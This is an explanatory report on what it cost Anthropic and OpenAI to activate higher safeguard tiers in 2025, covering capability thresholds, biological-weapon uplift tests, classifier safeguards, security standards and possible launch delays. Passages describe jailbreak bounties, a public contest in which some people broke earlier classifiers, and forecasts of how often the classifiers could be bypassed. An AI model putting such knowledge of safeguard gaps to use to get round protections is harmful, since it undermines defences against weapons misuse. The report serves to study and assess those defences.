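# What it cost AI developers to activate higher safeguard tiers in 2025

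## Higher safeguard tiers and the costs they can impose

In 2025 the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI each released a product under stricter protections than they normally used. Anthropic did so in May with Claude Opus 4, a large language model, and OpenAI did so in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. Both companies mainly feared that a model might know enough to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Neither had shown that its model could do this, but both applied the protections as a precaution. The protections took staff time and computing power, inconvenienced customers, and may have caused delays.

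Both companies were following their own rules. A safety framework is a published policy in which a frontier developer (a company training models at or near the limit of current capability) ties the protections it must have in place to what its models can do. Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. By August 2025 such frameworks were standard enough for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to write a sample one for an imaginary developer. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), METR's sample, draws mostly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

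Developers revise these documents often. The versions that governed the 2025 decisions were Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, in effect from May 14, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, dated April 15. Anthropic's 2025 text is no longer in force, as the company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July.

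### From threshold to tier

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer must apply stronger protections. Anthropic's threshold for amateur weapon-making is CBRN-3, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A model crosses it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. In an appendix, Anthropic explains that the test is how much further would-be attackers with funding, up to a year to work and no specialist knowledge would get with full access to the model than with the online resources of 2023.

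A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons in a separate category for further research. The tier above High is "Critical", which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as capability that could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm, while High capability could widen existing routes.

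Neither company defines its threshold precisely. ailabwatch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI's wording leaves open whether a High model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic admits in a footnote that it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold, and says it works from an unpublished list of worrying capabilities.

Because the threshold is blurry, the burden of proof matters. Under RSP 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model was safe enough for the lower tier. It had to argue that it had mapped the likely attackers and their routes, that tests gave strong evidence the model lacked the necessary skills, and that realistic attackers could not draw those skills out with better prompting or further training. It also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. If it could not make this case, it had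 to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated a "substantial period" in which models would not be demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still could not rule out the danger.

In a precautionary activation, a developer applies the higher tier because it cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, without having found that it has. OpenAI's framework leaves more to judgement. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal leaders, weighs the test results and can find that a model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper testing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* for the July launch acknowledged that the company had no "definitive evidence" of High capability and had chosen to be cautious.

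A developer can also drop a tier it activated as a precaution. When Anthropic announced Opus 4, it said it might remove or adjust the new protections if further testing showed the model to be below the threshold. The company was therefore accepting an ongoing cost that it could later end, which is a smaller commitment than a permanent one.

### What the tiers demand

A safeguard tier is the set of protections that goes with a threshold. Until May 2025, Anthropic ran all its models under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), training them to refuse dangerous requests, running automated checks for misuse and defending against opportunistic thieves. The CBRN-3 threshold requires ASL-3, which has one standard for deployment and one for security.

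The deployment standard exists to make a model robust against people who keep trying to misuse it. RSP 2.2 sets seven criteria, under which Anthropic must:

1. make a compelling case that it has mapped the threats and the ways an attacker could turn the model to catastrophic use;
2. build several layers of defence, so that one catches what another misses;
3. show through red-teaming (simulated attacks by testers) that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently;
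4. find and fix jailbreaks, the prompting tricks that get round a model's protections, before they add much to the danger;
5. decide beforehand what evidence would show that risk is within the accepted range, and review it regularly;
6. set rules for when trusted users may have a version with reduced safeguards, and put equivalent controls in their place;
7. document how the model meets all of this when a partner company hosts it.

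None of the seven requirements includes a number. A note to the third makes explicit that it sets no hours of testing and no pass mark. Anthropic addressed the second mainly by placing classifiers around the model. These are smaller models or add-ons that screen requests and answers and block a defined kind of content. Much of the cost to customers comes from them.

The security standard protects the model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. A thief who copies them can run the model without any classifiers. Anthropic committed to being highly protected against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and broad, untargeted hacking by states. It excluded states that target the company specifically and around ten other groups with comparable means. Among insiders, the earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2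 excluded every insider who has, or can request, access to the systems that handle the weights. A narrower standard is presumably cheaper to meet, and the change took effect in the same month as the launch.

Within that scope, Anthropic must model the threats, control access, secure the software and hardware it builds on, watch for intruders, plan independent audits and document how partners that host its models comply. It must also staff this work, and under the policy it expects roughly 5–10% of employees to work in security or closely related jobs. This is the closest ASL-3 comes to stating a cost.

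OpenAI's High tier is similar. It requires safeguards against misuse before the company releases the model to outsiders, and security controls while the model is still in development. OpenAI commits to closing off every plausible known route to severe harm through misuse, defining severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It can do this by showing that users cannot get the dangerous ability out of the model, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that the people with access are trustworthy. OpenAI lists possible measures, from deleting hazardous material from the training data to checking users' identities, but only as illustrations. It is firmer about the security controls, which it says it "will require". These include strict limits on access to models, staff on call around the clock and third-party audits. OpenAI does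 not specify what share of its staff should work on security.

Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) reported that, at the July launch, the High designation meant refusing prompts that might aid bioweapon development and flagging suspect requests for expert review. OpenAI decides whether such measures are enough. Its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, a board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. ailabwatch found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Several of Anthropic's criteria are unclear in the same way. This affects cost because a developer that judges its own safeguards has some control over how much it spends on them.

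### If the safeguards had not been ready

Anthropic concluded that its ASL-3 protections were in place when it released Opus 4. If they had not been, RSP 2.2 would have required far more expensive measures.

A company that could not show it had met the standard had to restrict both the model's release and further scaling. The mildest option was an interim measure that was quicker or simpler but gave the same level of assurance. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, had to approve it. Anthropic's examples include blocking the model's answers, switching to a weaker model for one subject, and moving the weights to an isolated network. Among measures that were safe enough, the company would pick the one that changed least for customers.

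If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic had to replace a model already in use with one below the threshold until the original met the deployment standard. If the failure was in security, it had to delete the weights. Until the required security was in place, it also could not train any model at least as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security, and would have to pause a training run that reached that level. This training limit applied only to security failures, so a developer that was late with its classifiers would lose sales of one model but could keep working on the next.

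Anthropic wrote that the stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary", and nobody had to impose them in May 2025. The observable costs from that year are therefore those of being ready to impose them.

Both frameworks also let the developer relax its safeguards in response to a less careful rival. Anthropic reserved the right to do so if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, reasoning that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's version has more conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. These clauses limit what a tier can cost, since a developer losing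 badly to a less careful competitor may be able to reduce its safeguards.

### Six kinds of cost

In a footnote to its June 2025 post *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI warned that its process could mean delaying a release, limiting who can use a model or turning features off, "even if it disappoints users".

- Delay. The model is finished and the safeguards are not. A model that could have gone on sale on the 1st of the month and waits until the 22nd for its classifiers has lost three weeks, in which a competitor may launch.
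- Computing. Classifiers run on the same kind of hardware as the model they guard. The usual measure is compute overhead, the extra computing as a percentage of what the model needs alone. If serving a model takes $100 million of computing a year and the classifiers take another $5 million, the overhead is 5%.
- Blocked users. A vaccine researcher asks an ordinary question about growing a virus and the classifier refuses it. This is a false positive, a legitimate request or answer wrongly blocked.
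- Restricted access. Here the refusal is deliberate. OpenAI trained its models to give the general public high-level biology and to hold back step-by-step laboratory instructions, and planned fuller access for vetted institutions. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes exemptions, which switch off certain classifier actions for organisations that have passed checks on their legitimacy, security and past conduct. A small laboratory with no existing relationship with the company may never get one.
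- Security and staff. Besides the salaries there is friction. An Anthropic employee who needs the model weights must use a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires.
- Lost revenue. A drug company tires of refusals and moves its account to a rival.

Blocked users and restricted access are easy to confuse because both look like a refusal to the user, but a better classifier reduces only the first. Lost revenue overlaps with several of the others, since customers mostly leave because of a delay, a refusal or a restriction. Adding all six together would count some losses twice.

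Some of these costs are money spent on computing, salaries, audits and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. The company records this spending in its accounts, even if outsiders never see them. Other costs are lost opportunities, such as the sales a delayed model would have made, which the accounts don't show. Computing can involve both kinds of cost. When it is scarce, a chip running a classifier could have served a paying customer instead, so a few cents of spending may also mean a larger lost sale. If safeguards waste a vaccine researcher's afternoon, that is a real loss, but it affects the developer only if the researcher cancels.

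### Compared with what?

The cost of a higher safeguard tier is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a company has 60 people working on security after the upgrade, but would have employed 45 of them anyway to guard customer data and trade secrets. The tier added the other 15. Likewise, the counterfactual delay is the time between a model's actual release and the unobserved date on which the company would have released it without the higher tier.

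The cost of activating ASL-3 has to be measured against a model that already had ASL-2 safeguards. Early preparation makes the cost harder to measure. When Anthropic (2026) set out its planned ASL-3 security measures in October 2024, on a page it still maintains, it noted that many were already in place. OpenAI had put early versions of its biological safeguards on o3, a model it rated below High, before ChatGPT agent existed. Activation therefore looks cheap when measured from just before each launch, but it costs more when measured against a company that had never expected to need the tier, because that comparison includes the early work. The second comparison better shows what the commitment cost, while the first is closer to what an executive faced in the final weeks before launch, when much of the money had already been spent.

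OpenAI, however, expects to reuse many safeguards in later releases, so attributing all the work to the first product overstates that product's share. Some measures also have benefits that partly offset the effort they require. Anthropic found that limiting the flow of data out of its secure systems forced it to learn where its data was going, which improved its ability to detect intruders.

Almost all the available figures come from the companies themselves, which often describe costs without giving numbers. In May 2025 Anthropic called its compute overhead "moderate" and said false positives had fallen significantly since the research stage, but it gave no number for either. Anthropic also had a declared interest in showing that costs were low, because RSP 2.2 presents the policy as a proof of concept that safety and innovation can go together, meant to encourage other developers to follow.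 A company can also gain from seeming to have made a sacrifice, so it may have reason to overstate costs.

Outsiders have mostly asked about these costs rather than estimated them. *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, from the investment research firm Morningstar, advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models, but it did not estimate either effect. RSP 2.2 promised an outside review roughly once a year of whether Anthropic had followed its own procedures, but that review would not have tested the cost figures.

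## How developers decided to activate the higher tier in 2025

Anthropic committed to the expense of stronger protections before it had test results for Claude Opus 4. In February 2025 it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2 because its tests put that model well short of the CBRN-3 threshold. But 3.7 Sonnet did show some improvement on proxy tasks, which stand in for steps in making a biological weapon, and Anthropic concluded that a model near the threshold was coming soon. It decided to launch its next top model with the stronger protections whether or not it had determined that the model needed them. The company said it wanted to be ready before its policy required the protections, and to start early because it expected the first version of them to need a lot of revision.

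By the time Opus 4 was ready for release, Anthropic had already done much of the work on the protections. It still had to decide whether to activate them, and for which models.

### What Anthropic found in Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the tests on Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, both released on May 22. An internal group called the Frontier Red Team ran the tests and wrote up the results, and a separate internal team criticised the write-up. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision. The testers tried versions of each model from several points in training, including "helpful-only" versions that would not refuse dangerous requests. For the internal report they recorded the best score that any version achieved, a cautious choice because it makes a model look more dangerous.

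Anthropic designed most of the tests to rule danger out. If a model does badly on one, the company can be fairly confident that the model is below the threshold. A good result shows only that the test can't rule the danger out. Proving that a model has crossed the threshold takes harder tests, usually trials with human participants, and Anthropic put less effort into those. This made "we can't rule it out" a likely conclusion for any improving model.

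In the test closest to the real threat, Anthropic hired outside participants and gave groups of eight to ten of them up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had internet access, and other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed scoring guide. Average scores were 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with Sonnet 4 and 63% for the group with Opus 4. Every participant made at least one critical error.

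The main published results, with the lines Anthropic had drawn in advance, were these:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial (score relative to control group) | 2.8× or less is acceptable | 2.53× | 1.70× | 1.53× |
| Long virology task 1 | under 50% clears the model, over 80% counts against it | 83% | 55% | lower |
| Long virology task 2 | same | 72% | 63.5% | lower |
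| Weapons knowledge questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 | 18 |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the expert average | above | above | above |

Opus 4 technically passed the planning trial, with a score 2.53 times the control group's against a limit of 2.8, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the danger. The arithmetic supports that judgment. The control group scored 25%, so the limit corresponds to a score of 70%. The Opus 4 group scored seven points below that, with a margin of error of 13 points either way, so a second trial of the same size could easily have exceeded the limit.

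Anthropic had also set an upper threshold, an uplift of 5× or a "raw uplift" of 0.8, at which a model would add significant risk. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a commentary on the launch, covers a problem that readers noticed with the 5× figure. Five times the 25% baseline is 125%, which is impossible. If raw uplift means a gap of 80 percentage points, that threshold was out of reach too. On that reading, the trial could have cleared Opus 4 or left the question open, but no result could have shown that the model added significant risk. In a reply in the same post, someone apparently from Anthropic's side conceded that the measure was odd in how it "caps out" and said that the company used several others.

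The other results were mixed. The most worrying was on the long virology tasks, which Anthropic developed with outside groups including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. Opus 4 scored above the 80% line on one of them. It did slightly worse than 3.7 Sonnet on the 33 knowledge questions, although Anthropic considered the marking unreliable. The questions with images were no longer informative, because even 3.7 Sonnet beat the average expert on them, and Anthropic considered that model well below the threshold.

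Expert opinion probably had considerable influence on the decision. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models over three days and reported substantially more risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. They also found mistakes serious enough to stop many would-be attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before.

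Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, described the risk more starkly than the system card did. In a TIME interview quoted in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, he said of someone trying to synthesise a virus like COVID or a more dangerous flu that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 under the old protections, so it bore the costs of ASL-3 for only one of the two models it launched that day. Most of the evidence supports that decision. Sonnet 4 scored only slightly higher than 3.7 Sonnet in the planning trial, and Deloitte's experts thought the two were about equally capable.

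However, Sonnet 4 scored between 50% and 80% on both long virology tasks, a range in which Anthropic's own rule called for further evaluation. The planning trial also used an earlier version of the model that was probably weaker than the released one. Anthropic disclosed this, planned more testing and did not expect its conclusion to change. The decision seems reasonable, but like the one on Opus 4, it depended on weighing conflicting results. A company that weighs them itself has some room to decide how many of its products carry the extra cost of the higher tier.

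### How Anthropic read its own standard

The ASL-3 deployment standard sets no numbers, so Anthropic had to decide what the standard required. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company could not set a numerical target because nobody has real-world statistics on people making weapons with AI. Anthropic interpreted the standard as requiring it to identify the most obvious and likely ways AI could help someone obtain and use such a weapon, and to put significant obstacles in the way.

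Anthropic considered and rejected stricter readings of its policy. One would have required it to guard against every path to harm, however unlikely, and another would have required its safeguards to work 100% of the time. Anthropic argued that the policy's requirements for monitoring and quick repairs would make little sense if nothing were ever supposed to get through. More broadly, it argued that the policy calls for "proportional" risk management, which would be at odds with extraordinarily restrictive measures that involve "disproportionate costs relative to their benefits" and might get in the way of its other work on risk.

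This passage limits what ASL-3 can cost, because on Anthropic's reading the standard never required a protection that costs far more than it seems to be worth. The company did not say how large a cost would be disproportionate, and it published its reading at launch, when it already knew which safeguards it had built. The argument for this reading is that perfection is impossible, so a standard that demanded it would ban the product. Anthropic also pointed out that when it made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any question. It understood the commitment as a promise to end that situation.

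The reading also let Anthropic focus its safeguards on universal jailbreaks that did not make the model much less useful. After consulting biosecurity specialists, the company assumed that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which would normally take such a jailbreak. It acknowledged that it had weaker protection against someone who needed only a little help, and that it was not certain such cases were as unlikely as it thought.

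Although the CBRN-3 threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the classifiers blocked only biological content at launch. Anthropic's announcement, as quoted in *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, explained that biological weapons account for "the vast majority of the risk". The same post notes that some jailbreaks publicised by outsiders involved chemical weapons, which the strongest protections did not cover. Anthropic also ran no chemical evaluations of its own. It relied on the British and American government institutes for those, while the US National Nuclear Security Administration handled nuclear and radiological tests. Limiting the classifiers to biological content also meant that they interfered with fewer legitimate users.

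Anthropic relied largely on attempts to break the obstacles to show that they were significant. In a public contest against an earlier set of classifiers, 339 people got a harmful answer to the first of eight questions, and four of them, who spent about 50 hours each on average, got answers to all eight. Those classifiers were larger than the ones on Opus 4 and blocked chemical rather than biological questions. Anthropic warned that the live system might be less robust, partly because the company had aimed to wrongly block fewer requests. But the new classifiers did better in automated tests, stopping 98.3% of a set of successful attacks, compared with 93.1% for a previous system.

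Anthropic forecast that a highly effective jailbreak would be publicly available on at most 10–20% of days. If such jailbreaks turned up much more often, it would consider "costly remediations". The company therefore judged that it had met its standard, while accepting that users might be able to bypass the main defence up to a fifth of the time. It thought even this overstated the danger, since jailbreaks usually make the model's answers worse.

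### Whether Anthropic had defined ASL-4 as promised

In the first version of its RSP, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the next tier up, by the time it reached ASL-3. On the day Opus 4 came out, Obsolete accused the company of breaking that promise because the policy then in force did not publicly define ASL-4.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Since then, an ASL has meant a set of protections, and the policy lists the capability thresholds separately. After the article appeared, the company added that the current policy defines the thresholds that would call for ASL-4. Anthropic staff made the same point more forcefully in public discussion and noted that the company had tested Opus 4 against those thresholds.

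The ASL-4 concern is a model that could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources. A bioengineering specialist questioned the models for Anthropic over two days and concluded that Opus 4 was unlikely to give experts much dangerous help. Both new models also clearly failed four of six computer-based biology tasks. Anthropic described its understanding of the ASL-4 threat as preliminary.

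Obsolete answered that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to have "warning sign evaluations" as well as thresholds before training an ASL-3 model. The May 2025 policy also left the ASL-4 protections against CBRN misuse to be specified in a future update. Anthropic had set the thresholds and run tests against them, so the accusation that ASL-4 was undefined goes too far. But it had not done everything it originally promised, and few people noticed when it changed the promise. The change appeared in a marked-up PDF linked from the version history but not in the summary on the page.

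One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked whether Anthropic had technically broken its word, since it had applied ASL-3 only as a precaution. That defence is consistent with the literal wording of the promise, but it fits poorly with a policy under which failing to rule out that a model has reached a threshold has the same consequences as the model reaching it.

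In May 2025, nobody outside Anthropic could say what the next tier would require, so outsiders could not estimate its cost. Anthropic could also change the requirements. A company spokesperson disputed that it could do so at any time, because changes need the board's approval in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. The procedure is real, but everyone involved belongs to a structure the company designed. Anthropic had used the procedure eight days before the launch to narrow the security standard.

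### ChatGPT agent

In July, OpenAI had a smaller capability jump to cite for ChatGPT agent. The product combined two existing tools: deep research, which reads many web pages and writes a report, and Operator, which controls a web browser. Its underlying model belonged to the same family as o3, which OpenAI had released in April and rated below High.

On most of its biological tests, OpenAI found little difference between the two. The agent did no better than earlier models on 350 virology troubleshooting questions, where even the much older GPT-4o beat the human average. It scored higher than the other models on a test of spotting errors in laboratory procedures, but below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. On questions about hands-on know-how, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert, but none reached the score experts achieved as a group.

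Eight SecureBio staff tried a version of the agent without safeguards and rated it about level with o3, but better at finding and combining many sources. On ten hard questions of that kind, the agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison favours the agent. During testing, the product apparently changed and began to answer after a few seconds, which pulled its scores below o3's on two other benchmarks. SecureBio's testers still thought that the agent's skill with sources gave it some new abilities that would be particularly useful to an attacker.

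OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the unguarded version. They judged its knowledge to be close to a specialist's and thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience. They expected beginners to struggle because they lack practical skill and judgement. The agent still gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

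OpenAI argued for applying the High safeguards without definitive evidence because small improvements add up. Earlier models had already been "on the cusp", and although each recent improvement looked minor, together they could carry a model over the threshold without any one release appearing to do it. This is a good argument against comparing each model only with the last one, but it applies nearly as well to o3. If the models were on the cusp in April and the agent was only a small step further, OpenAI could have activated the tier three months earlier on much the same evidence. It had been working on biological safeguards for more than a year, and having them ready by July may explain the timing as well as the test results do.

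OpenAI also tested novices, who were contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology. They took two one-hour quizzes on dangerous biological agents, one with ordinary internet search and one with ChatGPT agent as well. On one topic the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the other it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations, and found no evidence that the benefit exceeded that (p = 0.95 and 0.99).

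This result is weaker evidence about the threshold than it may seem. The study was not designed to detect a small or moderate benefit. More importantly, participants used an early version of the product with its safeguards on, so the study tested the model and its protections together. OpenAI reasonably listed the result as evidence that the safeguards work, but it can't show what novices would do with the model without safeguards, and OpenAI had no trial of that kind. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial.

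Public statements by OpenAI staff were firmer than the test results. Boaz Barak, a member of the company's technical staff, wrote that the idea that models only repeat what a search would find "may have been true in 2024" but no longer was. He granted that nobody could say for sure that ChatGPT Agent would enable a novice to do severe harm, but thought that releasing it without strong protections would have been "deeply irresponsible", according to Nolan's *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (2025).

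OpenAI went somewhat beyond its own threshold, which concerned help to novices. The experts it consulted also worried about help to people who already have the skills, so OpenAI designed its safeguards to cover them too. It screened all of the agent's traffic and openly accepted that this would sometimes block safe requests.

### GPT-5

On August 7, three weeks after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI released GPT-5 and also treated its reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as High. It again said it had no definitive evidence for this classification, but its main reason was different. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company wanted its organisation to be ready for later updates that might make the model more capable. The activation was in effect practice on a released product, and the reasoning is close to Anthropic's after 3.7 Sonnet.

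The test results gave OpenAI even less reason to act than in July. SecureBio found the new model broadly similar to o3, a little weaker on some tests and a little stronger on others. Its scores, as percentages of questions answered correctly, also included Grok 4, the model that Elon Musk's company xAI had released in July:

| Model | Virology (text only) | Human pathogens | Molecular biology | World-Class Biology |
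|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 44.8 | 58.3 | 49.2 | 44.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 46.0 | 53.7 | 48.0 | 47.6 |
| Grok 4 | 45.8 | 51.4 | 51.7 | 37.4 |
| Human experts | not given | 30.8 | 32.4 | not given |

OpenAI rated o3 below High in April and treated gpt-5-thinking as High in August, though the two models had nearly the same scores, so the label reflects the company's policy at the time at least as much as it reflects the model. Human experts scored well below both models.

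A false alarm had greater consequences for GPT-5 than for ChatGPT agent because GPT-5 succeeded OpenAI's main models. OpenAI extended its two-stage screening to all traffic for gpt-5-thinking and its smaller version. It had built that screening for the agent, so it had already paid much of the development cost.

### Decisions at other companies, and gpt-oss

Google made a similar choice on August 1 with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that spends longer on hard problems. The model had reached the company's early-warning level for CBRN, which is set below the actual threshold, so Google added protections as a precaution. xAI launched Grok 4 without publishing a safety evaluation, then in August released a short document describing filters for biological and chemical requests. The SecureBio scores suggest xAI had about as much reason for caution as OpenAI did.

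A contrasting case is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released on August 5 after postponing them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so the developer cannot screen requests or ban accounts, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing. OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and found that it stayed below High.

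OpenAI could accept the High label for ChatGPT agent and add classifiers. For gpt-oss, the label would probably have meant not releasing the model, because its main safeguards would have been useless once the weights were public. OpenAI therefore had a strong interest in finding that gpt-oss was below High. Its test was unusually demanding, since OpenAI acted as an attacker instead of only measuring the model as shipped. But within the same week, it treated gpt-5-thinking as High without definitive evidence, when it could still release that model with safeguards, and relied on test results to clear gpt-oss, when it probably could not. The evidence may well justify both decisions, but they show that these companies took precautions most readily where they could add safeguards and still sell the product.

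### What was known by February 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic was unsure how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge. Most of the experts it had surveyed thought such skill was an important barrier, but some thought its importance was overstated. Anthropic also did not know how an uplift score from a written exercise translates into real danger, and had funded longer studies to find out.

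By February 2026, researchers had published a randomised trial that tested novices on laboratory work rather than written plans. The novices attempted a series of harmless biology tasks, one group with AI models from mid-2025 and the other with only the internet. Few people in either group finished the whole series, and the AI models made no significant difference to how many did. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual steps.

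The trial weakens the more alarming reading of the planning exercise, in which people with Opus 4 scored two and a half times as high as people without it. It isn't conclusive, because a trial in which so few people succeed can miss a modest benefit, and by the time it appeared the companies were selling stronger models than the ones it tested. Other evidence was just as hard to interpret, and nine months after the first activation, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could say whether its model had needed the higher tier. Under the burden of proof in RSP 2.2, that uncertainty was enough to keep the protections on, and Anthropic kept paying for them.

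## Whether the decisions delayed any release

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a figure for how long its higher safeguard tier delayed a product. Neither appears to have announced a launch date in advance for Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent, so there is no missed deadline to measure from. OpenAI did miss an announced date for gpt-oss, its open-weight release, and cited safety testing, but it never applied the higher tier to that model. Estimates for Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent therefore have to be based on the order in which each company did the work, with gpt-oss as a comparison.

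### How early preparation removes a delay

A model can launch only when both it and its safeguards are ready. Suppose a model will be ready on May 1 and its classifiers need ten weeks of work. If that work starts on April 1, it ends on June 10 and delays the launch by almost six weeks, but if it starts in mid-February, it ends in late April and causes no delay. In general, if the work starts at time *s* and takes *w*, and the model is ready at time *m*, the delay is max(0, *s* + *w* − *m*).

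Both teams do ten weeks of work, so starting early doesn't make the safeguards cheaper to build. The company that starts early pays salaries in February and avoids losing sales in May, but it has to commit before it knows whether the model will need the safeguards.

Waiting for test results can also delay a launch. Anthropic noted in May 2025 that as models approach a threshold, "it takes longer to determine their status", and argued in its launch announcement that proactively applying a higher standard "simplifies model releases". With ASL-3 active, Anthropic only had to rule out the need for ASL-4 before the launch, and it could keep testing Opus 4 against the CBRN-3 threshold while customers used it. Nine months later it still had no answer, so settling the question first would have delayed the release by at least that long.

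Whether activating ASL-3 delayed Opus 4 depends on what Anthropic would have done otherwise. If it would have held the model until it could clear it for ASL-2, ASL-3 probably brought the launch forward. If it would have had no such policy and sold the model as soon as it worked, ASL-3 either delayed the launch or made no difference. An upper limit on the cost has to assume the second case.

### Claude Opus 4

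Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4 on May 22. It committed to the stronger protections between the two launches, so that decision can't have delayed a release by more than about three months. A delay close to that long would mean Opus 4 was almost finished when 3.7 Sonnet came out.

Before Opus 4 launched, Anthropic and HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, offered researchers rewards for breaking the new ASL-3 classifiers on 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the researchers had taken part in an earlier programme in 2024. Anthropic reported that the bounty and its other red-teaming had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that it had identified fixes for them. When Opus 4 launched, Anthropic made the bounty permanent and moved it to the new model.

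The early start described above makes a long delay unlikely but doesn't rule out a short one. Testers working with 3.7 Sonnet could find holes in the classifiers, but they couldn't show how Opus 4 itself would respond to an attack that got through. Anthropic was also still updating the classifiers and testing the updates before launch. If one of those tests had gone badly, the repair might have taken a while, since Anthropic expected to need "days to weeks" to reinforce its classifiers against a newly discovered jailbreak.

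The release date of Claude Sonnet 4 is weak, indirect evidence that the new classifiers delayed Claude Opus 4 only briefly or not at all. Anthropic released both models on the same day, although Sonnet 4, at ASL-2, didn't need the classifiers. If the classifiers had delayed Opus 4 by a month, Anthropic could have released Sonnet 4 first and started earning money from it. But companies like to launch a family of models together, so Anthropic may have held Sonnet 4 back for a joint announcement.

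A company can also avoid a delay by easing the requirement. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on May 14. If it had not yet met the older version, keeping that version could have meant postponing Opus 4 or finding an interim measure, even if the narrower one caused no delay. Nothing public shows that Anthropic made the change to avoid a delay, and it may have met both versions.

### ChatGPT agent

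OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in stages, and some customers waited much longer than others. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the launch post of July 17, promised access that day for Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month. Subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan and the Team plan would follow over the next few days, and Enterprise and Education customers in the coming weeks. The actual dates were these:

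| Customers | Access | Days after launch | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, outside Europe | July 17 | 0 | none needed |
| Plus and Team, start | July 21 | 4 | demand higher than expected |
| Plus and Team, complete | July 24 | 7 | demand higher than expected |
| Enterprise and Education | August 8 | 22 | staged release, announced at launch |
| European Economic Area and Switzerland | unclear | unclear | OpenAI was "still working on" access |

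The biological safeguards can't explain the wait for Plus and Team subscribers, because the safeguards were already running when Pro subscribers got the product on July 17, and later customers used the same product with the same classifiers. BGR's *Demand For ChatGPT Agent Is So High* (2025) quoted OpenAI's explanation that demand had been "higher than expected". The Bridge Chronicle's *OpenAI Finally Rolling Out ChatGPT Agent for Eligible Users After Week-Long Delay* (2025) attributed the delay to technical issues, which may have been a shortage of computing power caused by that demand. Screening uses some computing power, so it could have made a shortage slightly worse.

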